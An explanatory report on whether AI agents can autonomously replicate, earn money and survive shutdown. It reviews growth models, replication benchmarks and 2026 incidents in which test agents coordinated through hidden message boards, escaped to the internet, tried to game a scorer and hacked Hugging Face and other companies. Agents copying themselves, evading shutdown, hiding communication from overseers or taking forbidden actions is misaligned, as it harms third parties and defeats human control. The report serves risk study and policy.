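At a shutdown rate of 3% a day, a copy of the agent lasts 33 days on average and makes about $667, more than enough to pay for a successor. At 6%, it lasts about 17 days and makes $333, too little to pay for one.

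With these figures, fairly small changes determine whether the population grows. If better fraud controls cut each copy's income from $60 to $52, growth stops even at the lower shutdown rate. Defenders could stop the growth without finding every copy, but eliminating the population would take much longer. A population of 1,000 that shrank by 1% a day would take nearly two years to fall to a single copy, and in that time the surviving copies might find a better source of income.

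The formula unrealistically holds income and the shutdown rate constant. Thousands of copies selling the same service would drive down its price, and a large population would attract more police attention than a small one. Both effects would slow growth. But the first copies shut down would tend to be the easiest to find, so the shutdown rate might then fall.

The example also treats each copy as a separate purchase, but a large model does not fit on one cheap server. Suppose it needs 20 servers with eight chips each, and each chip rents for $2 an hour. One installation then costs $7,680 a day. If it can run 300 agents at once, each costs only about $26 a day, but the population cannot grow by one agent at a time. The agents have to raise the money for another whole installation, which is easier to notice than a single server, and 300 agents are lost whenever somebody finds one. Agents running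 a smaller model would avoid this problem but would probably earn less.

### METR's change of priorities

By July 2024, METR was concentrating on whether AI could speed up AI research. Barnes explained to Filan that once models could do that, any other danger might arrive very quickly. If security was poor, someone could also steal the model and use it to reach those dangers. She thought of research ability more as a way to judge how early a developer needs to stop than as a threat in itself. Filan suggested that tests of research skill are also easier to staff, because the people who understand the subject also understand the models. Barnes said she had not thought of that but agreed it was a good point.

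In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR still listed "rogue replication" as one of two precursors to a serious risk of AI takeover. The other was AI that sped up researchers more than tenfold or otherwise set off a rapid intelligence explosion. METR thought the overall risk of takeover was likely to be low if AI systems lacked the abilities needed for either.

METR's definition had become more demanding by then. A system had to be able to acquire and maintain the resources it needed to operate independently of humans, and to evade attempts to shut those resources down. Wijk had asked only for plausible resilience. METR judged that agents developed over the following six months were unlikely to meet the new definition if progress stayed on trend. Hiding from police and fraud investigators takes great reliability, and agents that could solve hour-long programming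 problems were still making catastrophic errors when they tried to stock a vending machine. The forecast ran only until the spring of 2026, and METR warned that a breakthrough could make it wrong.

### Would weak replicators do much harm?

AI safety researchers debated the threshold at length in 2024. One objection was that an agent could cross it and still be fairly harmless. To run a small online business and rent servers, an agent might need the skills of a decent software engineer, and most software engineers could not cause a catastrophe. The more plausible routes to disaster involve hacking at an expert level or beyond. On this view, the world might have to live with rogue agents much as it lives with computer viruses. They would be a nuisance and might even kill some people, but the harm would be small compared with the benefits of AI.

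Defenders of the threshold conceded much of this. Wijk said he was not claiming that people should concentrate on the threat of a disaster caused by rather dim self-replicating agents. Defenders valued the threshold mainly as a limit on danger, because an agent that cannot keep itself running is unlikely to do anything much worse on its own. They added that an agent that can keep itself running needs only moderate skill at improving itself or training a successor for the situation to become frightening.

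The defence is sound, but it supports a different policy from the one the threshold originally served. It gives a developer a reason to continue while its models are below the threshold. A duty to pause above the threshold also requires evidence that serious harm would follow closely enough to justify the delay. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion when it turned its own replication threshold into a checkpoint for further tests.

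It is unclear how much time would pass between replication and serious harm. If it were several years, developers could probably cross the threshold, watch what happened and improve their defences. If it were a few months, they would have little time to do that, and the case for stopping at the threshold would be much stronger.

### Could rogue agents keep up with the labs?

Rogue agents would have to work in hiding, with much less computing power than a leading lab, while people tried to shut them down. Meanwhile, the labs' models would keep improving, and the labs could use them to look for the rogue agents. If the rogue population grew until it was spending millions of dollars on computing, it would be a large criminal organisation, which the authorities have many ways of detecting.

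Critics compared worrying about rogue agents to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to build something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. In their analogy, North Korea would fall further behind each year, and the two larger powers could deal with it together if they ever settled their own race. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes nearly the opposite point with the same country, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft despite its isolation. Neither comparison is exact, because North Korea's territory protects its hackers from foreign police, while rogue agents would have no territory, though they would also have no bodies to arrest.

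The defenders replied that agents good at hacking might steal the labs' advances instead of making their own, or might survive without keeping up. They added that chips are spread across many countries, some of which may be slow to impose controls, and that governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks completely, even with great effort. Wijk accepted that the world could shut rogue agents out of most of the chip supply, but he doubted that it could easily shut down all the agents.

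Governments also might not make the effort. One participant knew of no country with a law against an autonomous AI that otherwise obeyed the law. If the agents behaved like quiet small businesses, politicians might wait for proof of serious harm before acting. In the growth example, this delay would keep the shutdown rate low in the early months, when the population was smallest and easiest to remove.

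The reply most relevant to a pause is that rogue agents fall behind only while the labs keep going, so they could catch up if developers stopped. Critics answered that a world organised enough to pause AI development could also cut off most of the agents' computing power. That would help, but the agents might be harder to stop than the labs, because they don't need employees, who make a company easier to track and shut down. One defender guessed, without a calculation, that fairly powerful AIs at large would make a serious effort to slow down about 20% less likely to work. It seems right that they would make success less likely. Anyone who expects the world to need a pause eventually therefore has some reason to want it before self-sustaining agents are loose, even if those agents would do little harm themselves.

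### Danger inside the company

An agent working inside an AI company does not have to earn money or find servers, because the company provides the computing power. Barnes described to 80,000 Hours how a model might secretly take over some of a lab's computers, disguise their activity and use them to improve itself. Such an agent might fail Wijk's test because it was very bad at earning money online, but it could still be more dangerous than an agent that passed, since it would be close to the development of the next generation of models.

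In May 2026, METR published work on whether agents could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses that work, suggests that agents might do so because training rewards them for solving problems aggressively by whatever means they can find, or at least for convincing people that they have solved them. An agent trained this way might take extra computing power just because it would help with the task, without any wish to escape or survive.

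Critics of the threshold argued more broadly in 2024 that while a few rogue agents struggled to keep running, companies would be deliberately using millions of others, some of them for very sensitive work such as AI research. If those agents were misaligned, they would already have the access that a rogue agent would have to gain. METR acknowledged in November 2025 that agents might contribute to a takeover by sabotaging AI developers or other institutions, without either of its two precursors.

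One possible reply is that both dangers are real. A company that discovers an unauthorised agent on its own machines can shut those machines down, but perhaps nobody could shut down agents spread around the world. The company has to discover the agent first, though, and a replication test does not ensure that it will. This is a serious weakness in using replication as the only trigger, because a developer could stay well below the threshold and still face the danger that critics consider more urgent.

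### Copies with human owners

Requiring that an agent manage without human help also means the trigger could miss agents that spread with it. If an agent earned more than it cost, its owner would want more copies, and could open the bank accounts, rent the servers and deal with the problems that the agent could not yet handle. The copies could therefore multiply before any agent was capable of ARA, and the owner might let them adapt in whatever way was most profitable.

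Some owners would have worse motives. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes self-replicating agents that people release deliberately from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and finds that the latter face additional barriers. It warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how AI and cryptocurrency technology interact, uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down, whether somebody built them to persist or they escaped from an ordinary service.

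ARC Evals' definition allows for a thief who supplies the weights and fine-tunes the model, but it concerns only what the agent can then do by itself. It does not cover a person who stays involved and makes up for the agent's weaknesses. To guard against that, a developer would have to act at a lower level of ability than the ARA threshold, and before anyone else could get the weights. Once the weights are public, a pause can keep their developer from building a more capable successor, but it cannot stop people from running the existing model.

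## How agents score on tests of earning, copying and surviving

Researchers have tested agents on parts of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) since 2023, nearly always in sealed environments and often one part at a time. They have tested copying far more thoroughly than earning or surviving.

### The 2023 pilot

ARC Evals' pilot study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested four agents on 12 tasks. Three ran on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. ARC Evals chose the tasks so that, in its view, an agent capable of ARA could do most of them. They ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to tricking a volunteer into giving up a university login.

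Each agent tried each task once, and nine of the 48 attempts succeeded. All four agents found the password. The best one, a GPT-4 agent that could delegate parts of a job to new sub-agents, also made a phone call through an online service, listed the BBC's most-read articles and looked up an election result. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a usable Bitcoin wallet and installing a small language model on a rented server.

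The agents often made sensible plans and then failed to recover when something went wrong. One researched a different person with the same name as the volunteer. Another had to make sure its own software would restart after a crash, but issued a command that would have shut the agent down if the software had really been running on that machine.

The agents failed despite substantial help. Researchers gave them accounts and credentials for most tasks. When a model refused, a researcher replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to continue, because the study tested ability, not willingness. ARC Evals' conclusion that these agents were far from autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) therefore seems well supported.

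It expressed much less confidence about the next generation. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had trained it between the two versions to be more helpful and less harmful, not to replicate. If ordinary training could have that side effect, a model's failure on these tests would soon stop being reassuring.

### Copying on a prepared machine

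A year later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that models could copy themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They told each model to replicate itself on the machine it was using, then left it alone. A trial counted as a success only if the copy was running separately from the original. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in nine.

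Some of the failures were basic. In three trials, Llama did not find a way to replicate. It sometimes started a dummy server instead of the model the copy needed. In another trial, an agent identified its own model server as the possible cause of a conflict and shut it down, which ended the run.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and somewhat harder follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They tested 32 systems, each of which had to install itself in a separate virtual machine. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the list of things to install, so the agents had to notice what was missing. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times. One model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded three times. Success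 rates rose with the models' general ability (a correlation of about 0.69).

These are real results, and people who thought that copying would need a frontier model were wrong. But the agents started with a great deal:

- a folder containing their own weights, their scaffolding and the scripts for starting both;
- a working login for the machine they were to copy themselves to;
- a suitable chip on that machine, at no cost;
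- an environment in which nobody was trying to stop them.

A competent administrator could do the same job by following a page of instructions. ARA also requires an agent to pay for the machine, keep the copy running despite opposition and find new income when a source fails. The Fudan experiments tested none of these abilities. The free machine and the lack of opposition made the task much easier, whereas providing the weights made little difference because an open-weight model could download its own.

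The 2024 study also reported that a model had copied itself to avoid being shut down. In that test, the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and told the model to copy itself first, so the model was following an instruction. The 2025 study describes some cases in which a model copied itself without an explicit instruction, after noticing during another task that people intended to shut it down. Those cases are evidence of what models tend to do, and add little to what the other trials showed about their ability.

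OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on replication tasks and reported little risk. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies failed to draw out their models' full ability, but concede that the companies published too little about their methods to confirm this. The tasks also differed: for example, OpenAI's test of acquiring resources involved a Bitcoin wallet, while Fudan supplied the login.

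### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute tried to cover the stages that the Fudan researchers had skipped. In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, divided autonomous replication into four domains:

- **Obtaining weights:** getting a copy of the model out of the place where its developer keeps it.
- **Obtaining resources:** acquiring money or computing power.
- **Replicating onto compute:** installing a working copy on new machines.
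- **Persistence:** keeping access to those machines for long periods and avoiding a return to human control.

They then broke each domain into smaller abilities they could test, and built 20 task families with 86 individual tasks. Each family is a set of variations on one job. (The institute's announcement gives the number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.) In one family, the agent has to open a cloud computing account, with simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to move a set of weights to a different server past security of varying strength. The family closest to full replication tests whether the agent can install copies of itself across a network, and whether a copy can then do the same.

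The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of the 20 when the institute counted only the hardest variants. But these scores are "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only about 6.7% of them has a 50% chance of at least one success in ten, so Claude could have failed most of its attempts in a family where it scored above 50%.

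Models did best on jobs with a well-defined interface. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose a machine of the right size and handle cryptocurrency payments. According to the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* announcement, they still could not get past realistic defences around a model's weights, struggled to set up a robust and lasting installation of an agent from scratch, and failed completely at the "know your customer" identity checks that banks and other financial services run on new clients. When asked for a convincing identity card, they often used code to draw a crude one from simple shapes. The institute expected that weakness to fade quickly, because much better image generators had come out since it ran the tests.

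Models may have been able to do some of the tasks they failed. They sometimes reported that they had finished a task when they had done nothing, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. A thief who retrained the model might remove those habits, so the scores could understate what a stolen model could do.

The institute meant RepliBench mainly to show when a model cannot replicate. If the benchmark breaks replication into the right component tasks, a model that cannot do some of them probably cannot replicate by itself in the real world, and a developer could use that in a safety case. But the inference holds only if the model cannot get around the step it fails. An agent that fails identity checks might pay in cryptocurrency, find a provider that does not check, or have a human accomplice. Black and colleagues warned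 that the ability to replicate could soon emerge "with human assistance". Passing every component is even weaker evidence that a model can replicate, and the institute does not claim that such a model could complete the whole process.

### Later scores and the problem of setting up

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60%. The pattern across domains had changed little. The leading models were best at getting computing power and money, and weakest at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

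The AI Security Institute does not appear to have published newer RepliBench scores, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the agents of late 2026. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examines whether a model will take forbidden actions, not whether it can replicate.

*DeployBench*, published in June 2026, tests whether agents can get the software behind a research paper running on a bare machine. The task is harmless, but it is much like what a replicating agent has to do with its own software, which is a step where agents have been weak. Five frontier models tried 51 tasks. The best passed 51% of them and the worst 7.8%.

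More than half of the failures, 102 of 181, came from agents that decided to stop before the software worked. In an office this is a nuisance, because a colleague finds the fault the next day, but a replicating agent has no colleague to check its work. If it wrongly concludes that its copy works and moves on, the copy is lost. All five models used the same scaffolding, though, and better scaffolding with a stricter final check might prevent many of these failures.

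### Copying across a network

Two studies published in 2026 no longer gave the agent a login for the target machine. They also tested whether copies could make further copies on other machines. In Fudan's 2024 study, a copy had copied itself, but only on a single machine.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May, the research organisation Palisade used a single prompt to instruct agents to break into another server on an isolated network and install a working model there, along with the software that made it an agent. Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. The Qwen agents copied their own weights.

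| Agent's model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 of 43 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 of 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 of 127 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Not given | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) |
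| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15% of its runs, not 33%. A lower success rate due to refusals is less reassuring for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

The most striking result is Claude's rise from 6% to 81% in nine months, but that score measures how often it installed somebody else's weaker model. A test of whether a developer's own model could escape would also include getting that model's weights past the company's security, which Palisade did not attempt. The Qwen results are closer to real self-replication, and in those tests a model small enough to run on one data-centre chip did as well as GPT-5.4.

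The conditions were easy in other ways. Each target had one simple weakness, no defences and hardware that could run the model, and the researchers told the agent where the target was. Palisade was testing whether an agent could carry out all the steps in sequence at all. Easy targets are reasonable for that purpose, but they make the success rates a poor guide to what would happen on a well-maintained network.

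Palisade also tested whether a copy could go on to copy itself. Starting from a successful first copy, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded at the next target in 9% of runs, and from there at a third in 6%. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen model started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. It ran for two hours and 41 minutes without human intervention before the researchers stopped it. This shows that such a chain is possible outside a single laboratory machine, but one run is too few to estimate how often it would work.

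Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Toronto, ran a longer and more varied test in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, around an open-weight model that runs on a single chip. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and spread to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

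Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by fixing a known list of flaws. This worm worked out an attack for each machine. It also exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training ended, by reading the published warnings about them. That is a limited form of the adaptation in ARA.

The researchers had seeded the network with common, known weaknesses, and no defenders were hunting for the worm. They had also chosen not to give it any means of hiding. The scaffolding contributed much of the worm's ability by supplying specialist knowledge that a small model lacks. Many of the 20 copies were not independent. Machines too weak to run the model had to send their questions to a copy on a stronger machine, so if defenders had found and switched off the few strong machines, the remaining copies would have had no model to query.

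In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether AI models could replicate using only small devices. They found that a model with nine billion parameters could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified version of the whole process. Zhou and Freeman estimated in October that small models would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

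Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) points out that the simplified version left out some security steps. A population on such devices might also grow slowly, doubling in days, which would give defenders some time. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

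### Earning and surviving

Neither the copying experiments nor the 2023 pilot required an agent to earn money, though one task in the pilot came close by involving a Bitcoin wallet. RepliBench did include money-making, and models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But simulated people have nothing to lose, and a few gifts would not provide a steady income to cover the cost of servers. METR remarked in late 2025 that agents made catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine, which also suggests that they would have struggled to earn a steady income, though models have improved a great deal since then.

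General tests of ability do not directly measure whether an agent can earn money. METR has published a suite of tasks that take experienced people up to a week, and an agent that did well on them would probably be employable. But METR describes the tasks as "not that closely tied to particular threat models". An agent might do excellent engineering work and still fail to find a client, get paid without a bank account or notice that a customer was cheating it.

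How much this matters depends on whether an agent has to pay for its computing power. The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran on stolen computing power, so each new copy cost its operator nothing. In the growth formula from the previous section, theft reduces both the running cost and the price of a new copy to almost zero. The number of badly protected machines that can run the model then limits growth, and income hardly matters. An agent that needs a large model would run out of such machines sooner than one that can run on a television box. Tests of earning therefore matter most for large models and for agents that try to stay within the law.

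Survival is the least tested part. In RepliBench's persistence tasks, an agent has the engineering job of building the sort of system it would need to control a network of machines. Palisade ended its demonstration after three copies, and the Toronto worm ran for a week with nobody looking for it. Researchers have in effect set the growth formula's shutdown rate to zero. They have good reasons, since a realistic test would need defenders, owners who notice that their machines have slowed down, and a cloud company's fraud department. It would also come close to training an agent to evade them.

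### From separate steps to a whole chain

RepliBench and the small-device study both found that agents could do many steps separately. Averaging the scores for such steps can badly overstate or understate how close agents are to replicating.

Suppose an agent has to get hold of its weights, find a machine, install itself and stay there, and that it succeeds at each step 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that it completes all four at the first attempt is:

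0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

So an agent that scored well on every test would fail more often than it succeeded. If it had only a 5% chance at one step and an 80% chance at each of the other three, its overall chance of succeeding would be about 2.6%, although its average score would be above 60%.

The steps may not be independent, and scores from separate tests cannot show whether they are. If the same runs fail at every step, the agent completes the chain 80% of the time. If each failure falls in a different run, 80% of runs fail at one of the four steps, and the agent completes the chain only 20% of the time. The test scores would be the same in both cases.

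Separate tests also start from a position that researchers have prepared, whereas each step in a chain starts from whatever the previous step left behind. A chain can therefore fail between steps. In Palisade's runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the agent took control of the target 64% of the time. It then had to hand over to a second agent to do the copying, and that second agent found the model's files in only 26% of runs. Separate tests of breaking in and copying could have left out the handover.

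Retries raise the figure. If the agent in the example can try each step twice, its chance of passing each one rises to 96%, and its chance of completing all four to 85%. If it instead has to start over after any failure, it has about a 79% chance of completing the whole chain within three attempts.

The Toronto experiment seems to provide a real case. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes what appears to be this worm. He reports that it succeeded about 80% of the time at finding a weakness, 53% at exploiting it and 88% at copying itself afterwards. Multiplied together, these rates give about a 37% chance of completing all three steps. After a week of repeated attempts, the worm had reached 62% of the network. If each attempt on each machine had an independent 37% chance of success, the worm should have reached nearly all of them. Probably it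 could not get into some machines however often it tried, or it ran out of time.

Retries make an even bigger difference to RepliBench's pass@10 scores. If a model has exactly a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at each of four tasks, it has about a 6% chance of completing all four with ten attempts at each. With one attempt at each, its chance is about one in 50,000. How many attempts an agent would really get depends on the step. It can try thousands of machines when looking for a badly protected one, but it may have only one chance to get its weights out of a secure company, because a failure would alert the security staff.

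Active opposition lowers the figure, most simply by making each step harder. If defenders cut the agent's chance at each step from 80% to 60%, its chance of completing all four at the first attempt falls from 41% to 13%. Defenders can also catch the agent when it fails, so that it can't try again. If it can retry each 80% step as often as it likes, but half of its failures get it caught, its chance of eventually passing a step is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 89%, and its chance of completing all four is 62%. Without the risk of capture, it would almost certainly complete all four eventually.

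A population grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody shuts it down. At a success rate of 41% per attempt, a copy needs three attempts, which yield about 1.2 successors. At 13% it needs eight, because three would yield only about 0.4 and the population would die out. The experiments give some idea of the success rate per attempt against weak targets, but almost none of how many attempts a copy would get.

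## Whether today's agents meet the replication threshold

In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against companies and people unconnected to the tests. The targets were real and some had defenders, whereas laboratory experiments on autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) had mostly lacked both real targets and defenders. But the incidents were not designed to measure ARA, and they provide good evidence about some parts of it and hardly any about others.

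### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The incident began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent could not open some files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet, because it had no internet access. It tried to get online through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. On 12 May, an agent with a similar problem used the service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were now using the service as a message board, and by 26 May some of them had used information from it to reach the internet. OpenAI published this history in August, after its own investigation.

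OpenAI staff had seen several signs of trouble. In late May, one team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board during a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. By then agents had administrator rights over the package service, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July outage had not understood the board's significance.

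The test that led to the attack was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than its commercial products have. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet and started a new board.

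*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that started the board passed its findings to a newer agent, which handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own task to take part in experiments whose results might help the others. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

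The agents were trying to pass the test. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got the flags. They spent days looking for ways to deceive it, and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

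Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

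On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents began running their own commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they expanded their initial access on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took a limited amount of other private data, along with many credentials. They also used accounts belonging to customers of two other companies. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced three days later that somebody had broken in.

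OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. The agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. By the time of the alert, the agents had been on the open internet for 11 days, and agents had been using some kind of message board for more than two months, with one interruption. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

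Wijk and colleagues, who carried out the outside investigation, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read them. They did not examine whether the agents under investigation would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also did not examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's network, so the account of it is OpenAI's own.

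### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. It found a fourth in August, and a much wider search found nothing as serious. In all four, Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted records. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no coordination with other agents or attempt at concealment.

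AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to find out what the models could do, according to its *Incident Report*. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026).

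### Each part of the definition

The evidence for the abilities that make up ARA varies a great deal from one to the next.

| Ability | Laboratory tests | 2026 incidents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning more than it costs | Occasional gifts from simulated people | One failed search for money | Not shown |
| Obtaining computing power | A worm ran on machines it had taken over | Agents controlled other companies' servers for a few days | Partly shown |
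| Installing its own weights | Small open-weight models, against easy targets | No known case | Partly shown |
| Adapting | A worm used newly published flaws | Agents regained lost access and found unknown flaws | Shown for technical obstacles |
| Withstanding shutdown | Hardly tested | Agents came back after a partial clean-up but not after a full one | Not shown |

No agent in these incidents covered its own costs. Mythos 5 came closest to trying. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email provider. An agent can often avoid paying by using free services, but not if it needs a lot of computing power.

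A swarm of 1,200 agents, like OpenAI's, would cost about $31,000 a day at the rate assumed earlier for a large model ($7,680 a day for every 300 agents). The real figure may well be higher, since the agents behind the attack used an unusually large amount of reasoning. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of API credits in six days just to analyse the transcripts. Nobody has shown an agent finding clients, getting paid and keeping up with bills of that size. That doesn't mean agents can't earn money, since one that can do days of skilled engineering could probably sell some of it.

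The evidence on computing power is better. Agents took over dozens of Hugging Face's servers and started new workloads on them. They also took control of an environment that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company. These were real systems that their owners had not set up for agents to take over. However, the agents used them to run commands, relay internet requests and search for data, while their own model kept running on computers that OpenAI had provided. Ordinary servers can host a small model at best, and the agents' access to Hugging Face lasted only a few days. The agents showed that they could steal computing power, but not that they could get and keep enough suitable hardware to run their own model.

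OpenAI's published timeline lists 16 events, and none is an agent copying a model's weights. An agent could still meet ARC Evals' definition of ARA without doing this, because the definition allows for somebody else to leak or steal the weights. The agent would then need to get its weights running somewhere new, which small open-weight models have done in the Fudan, Palisade and Toronto experiments. Installing a frontier model is harder because the agent has to divide the model among many machines and keep them working together, which none of those experiments tested.

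The OpenAI incident adds most to the evidence on adaptation. In early July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and erased their board. The day after testing resumed, agents were back online by a different route and had a new board that worked differently. Over the following days, they exploited several flaws that the software's makers had not known about. No researcher had planned these obstacles or made sure they could be solved.

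Two details make this less impressive. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when the first board and the stray internet access existed, and found that agents' unauthorised communication increased during a training run. So the agents may have learned to look for such openings, and the conditions in July were less new to them than they seem. The agents also showed poor judgement, spending days on an obstacle that did not exist after finding a correct answer almost at once. OpenAI was paying for the computing, but an agent that had to pay for its own servers could go bankrupt that way. ARC Evals' definition also includes self-improvement, and neither investigation describes agents retraining their model.

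As for shutdown, the agents recovered from the clean-up of early July, but the people who carried it out did not know what they were dealing with. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. Access gained by one group of agents could therefore outlast that group, which would make a real population of rogue agents harder to remove.

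But the agents did not start running again once people or circumstances stopped them. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at once, for reasons the outside investigators could not establish. These included the runs of every attack coordinator the investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, though it found one more version on 29 July. Some agents had arranged to send information to the board after their runs ended, which preserved what they had learned but did not keep them running.

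Wijk's draft also required one agent to combine all these abilities, but the evidence so far comes from different systems. The most inventive agents ran on an OpenAI model whose weights have never been reported to leave the company. The models that have copied themselves are smaller and less capable. No published test or incident shows one system matching that inventiveness and copying itself, let alone also covering its own costs and surviving opposition.

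Nobody has shown that today's agents meet the threshold, but they are far too capable for anyone to rule it out with simple tasks. The agents of 2026 have done harder things than the "necessary" tasks on Wijk's list, sometimes without permission. To argue that its best agent is below the threshold, a developer would have to show that the agent fails at something harder, such as earning a steady income or surviving a determined search.

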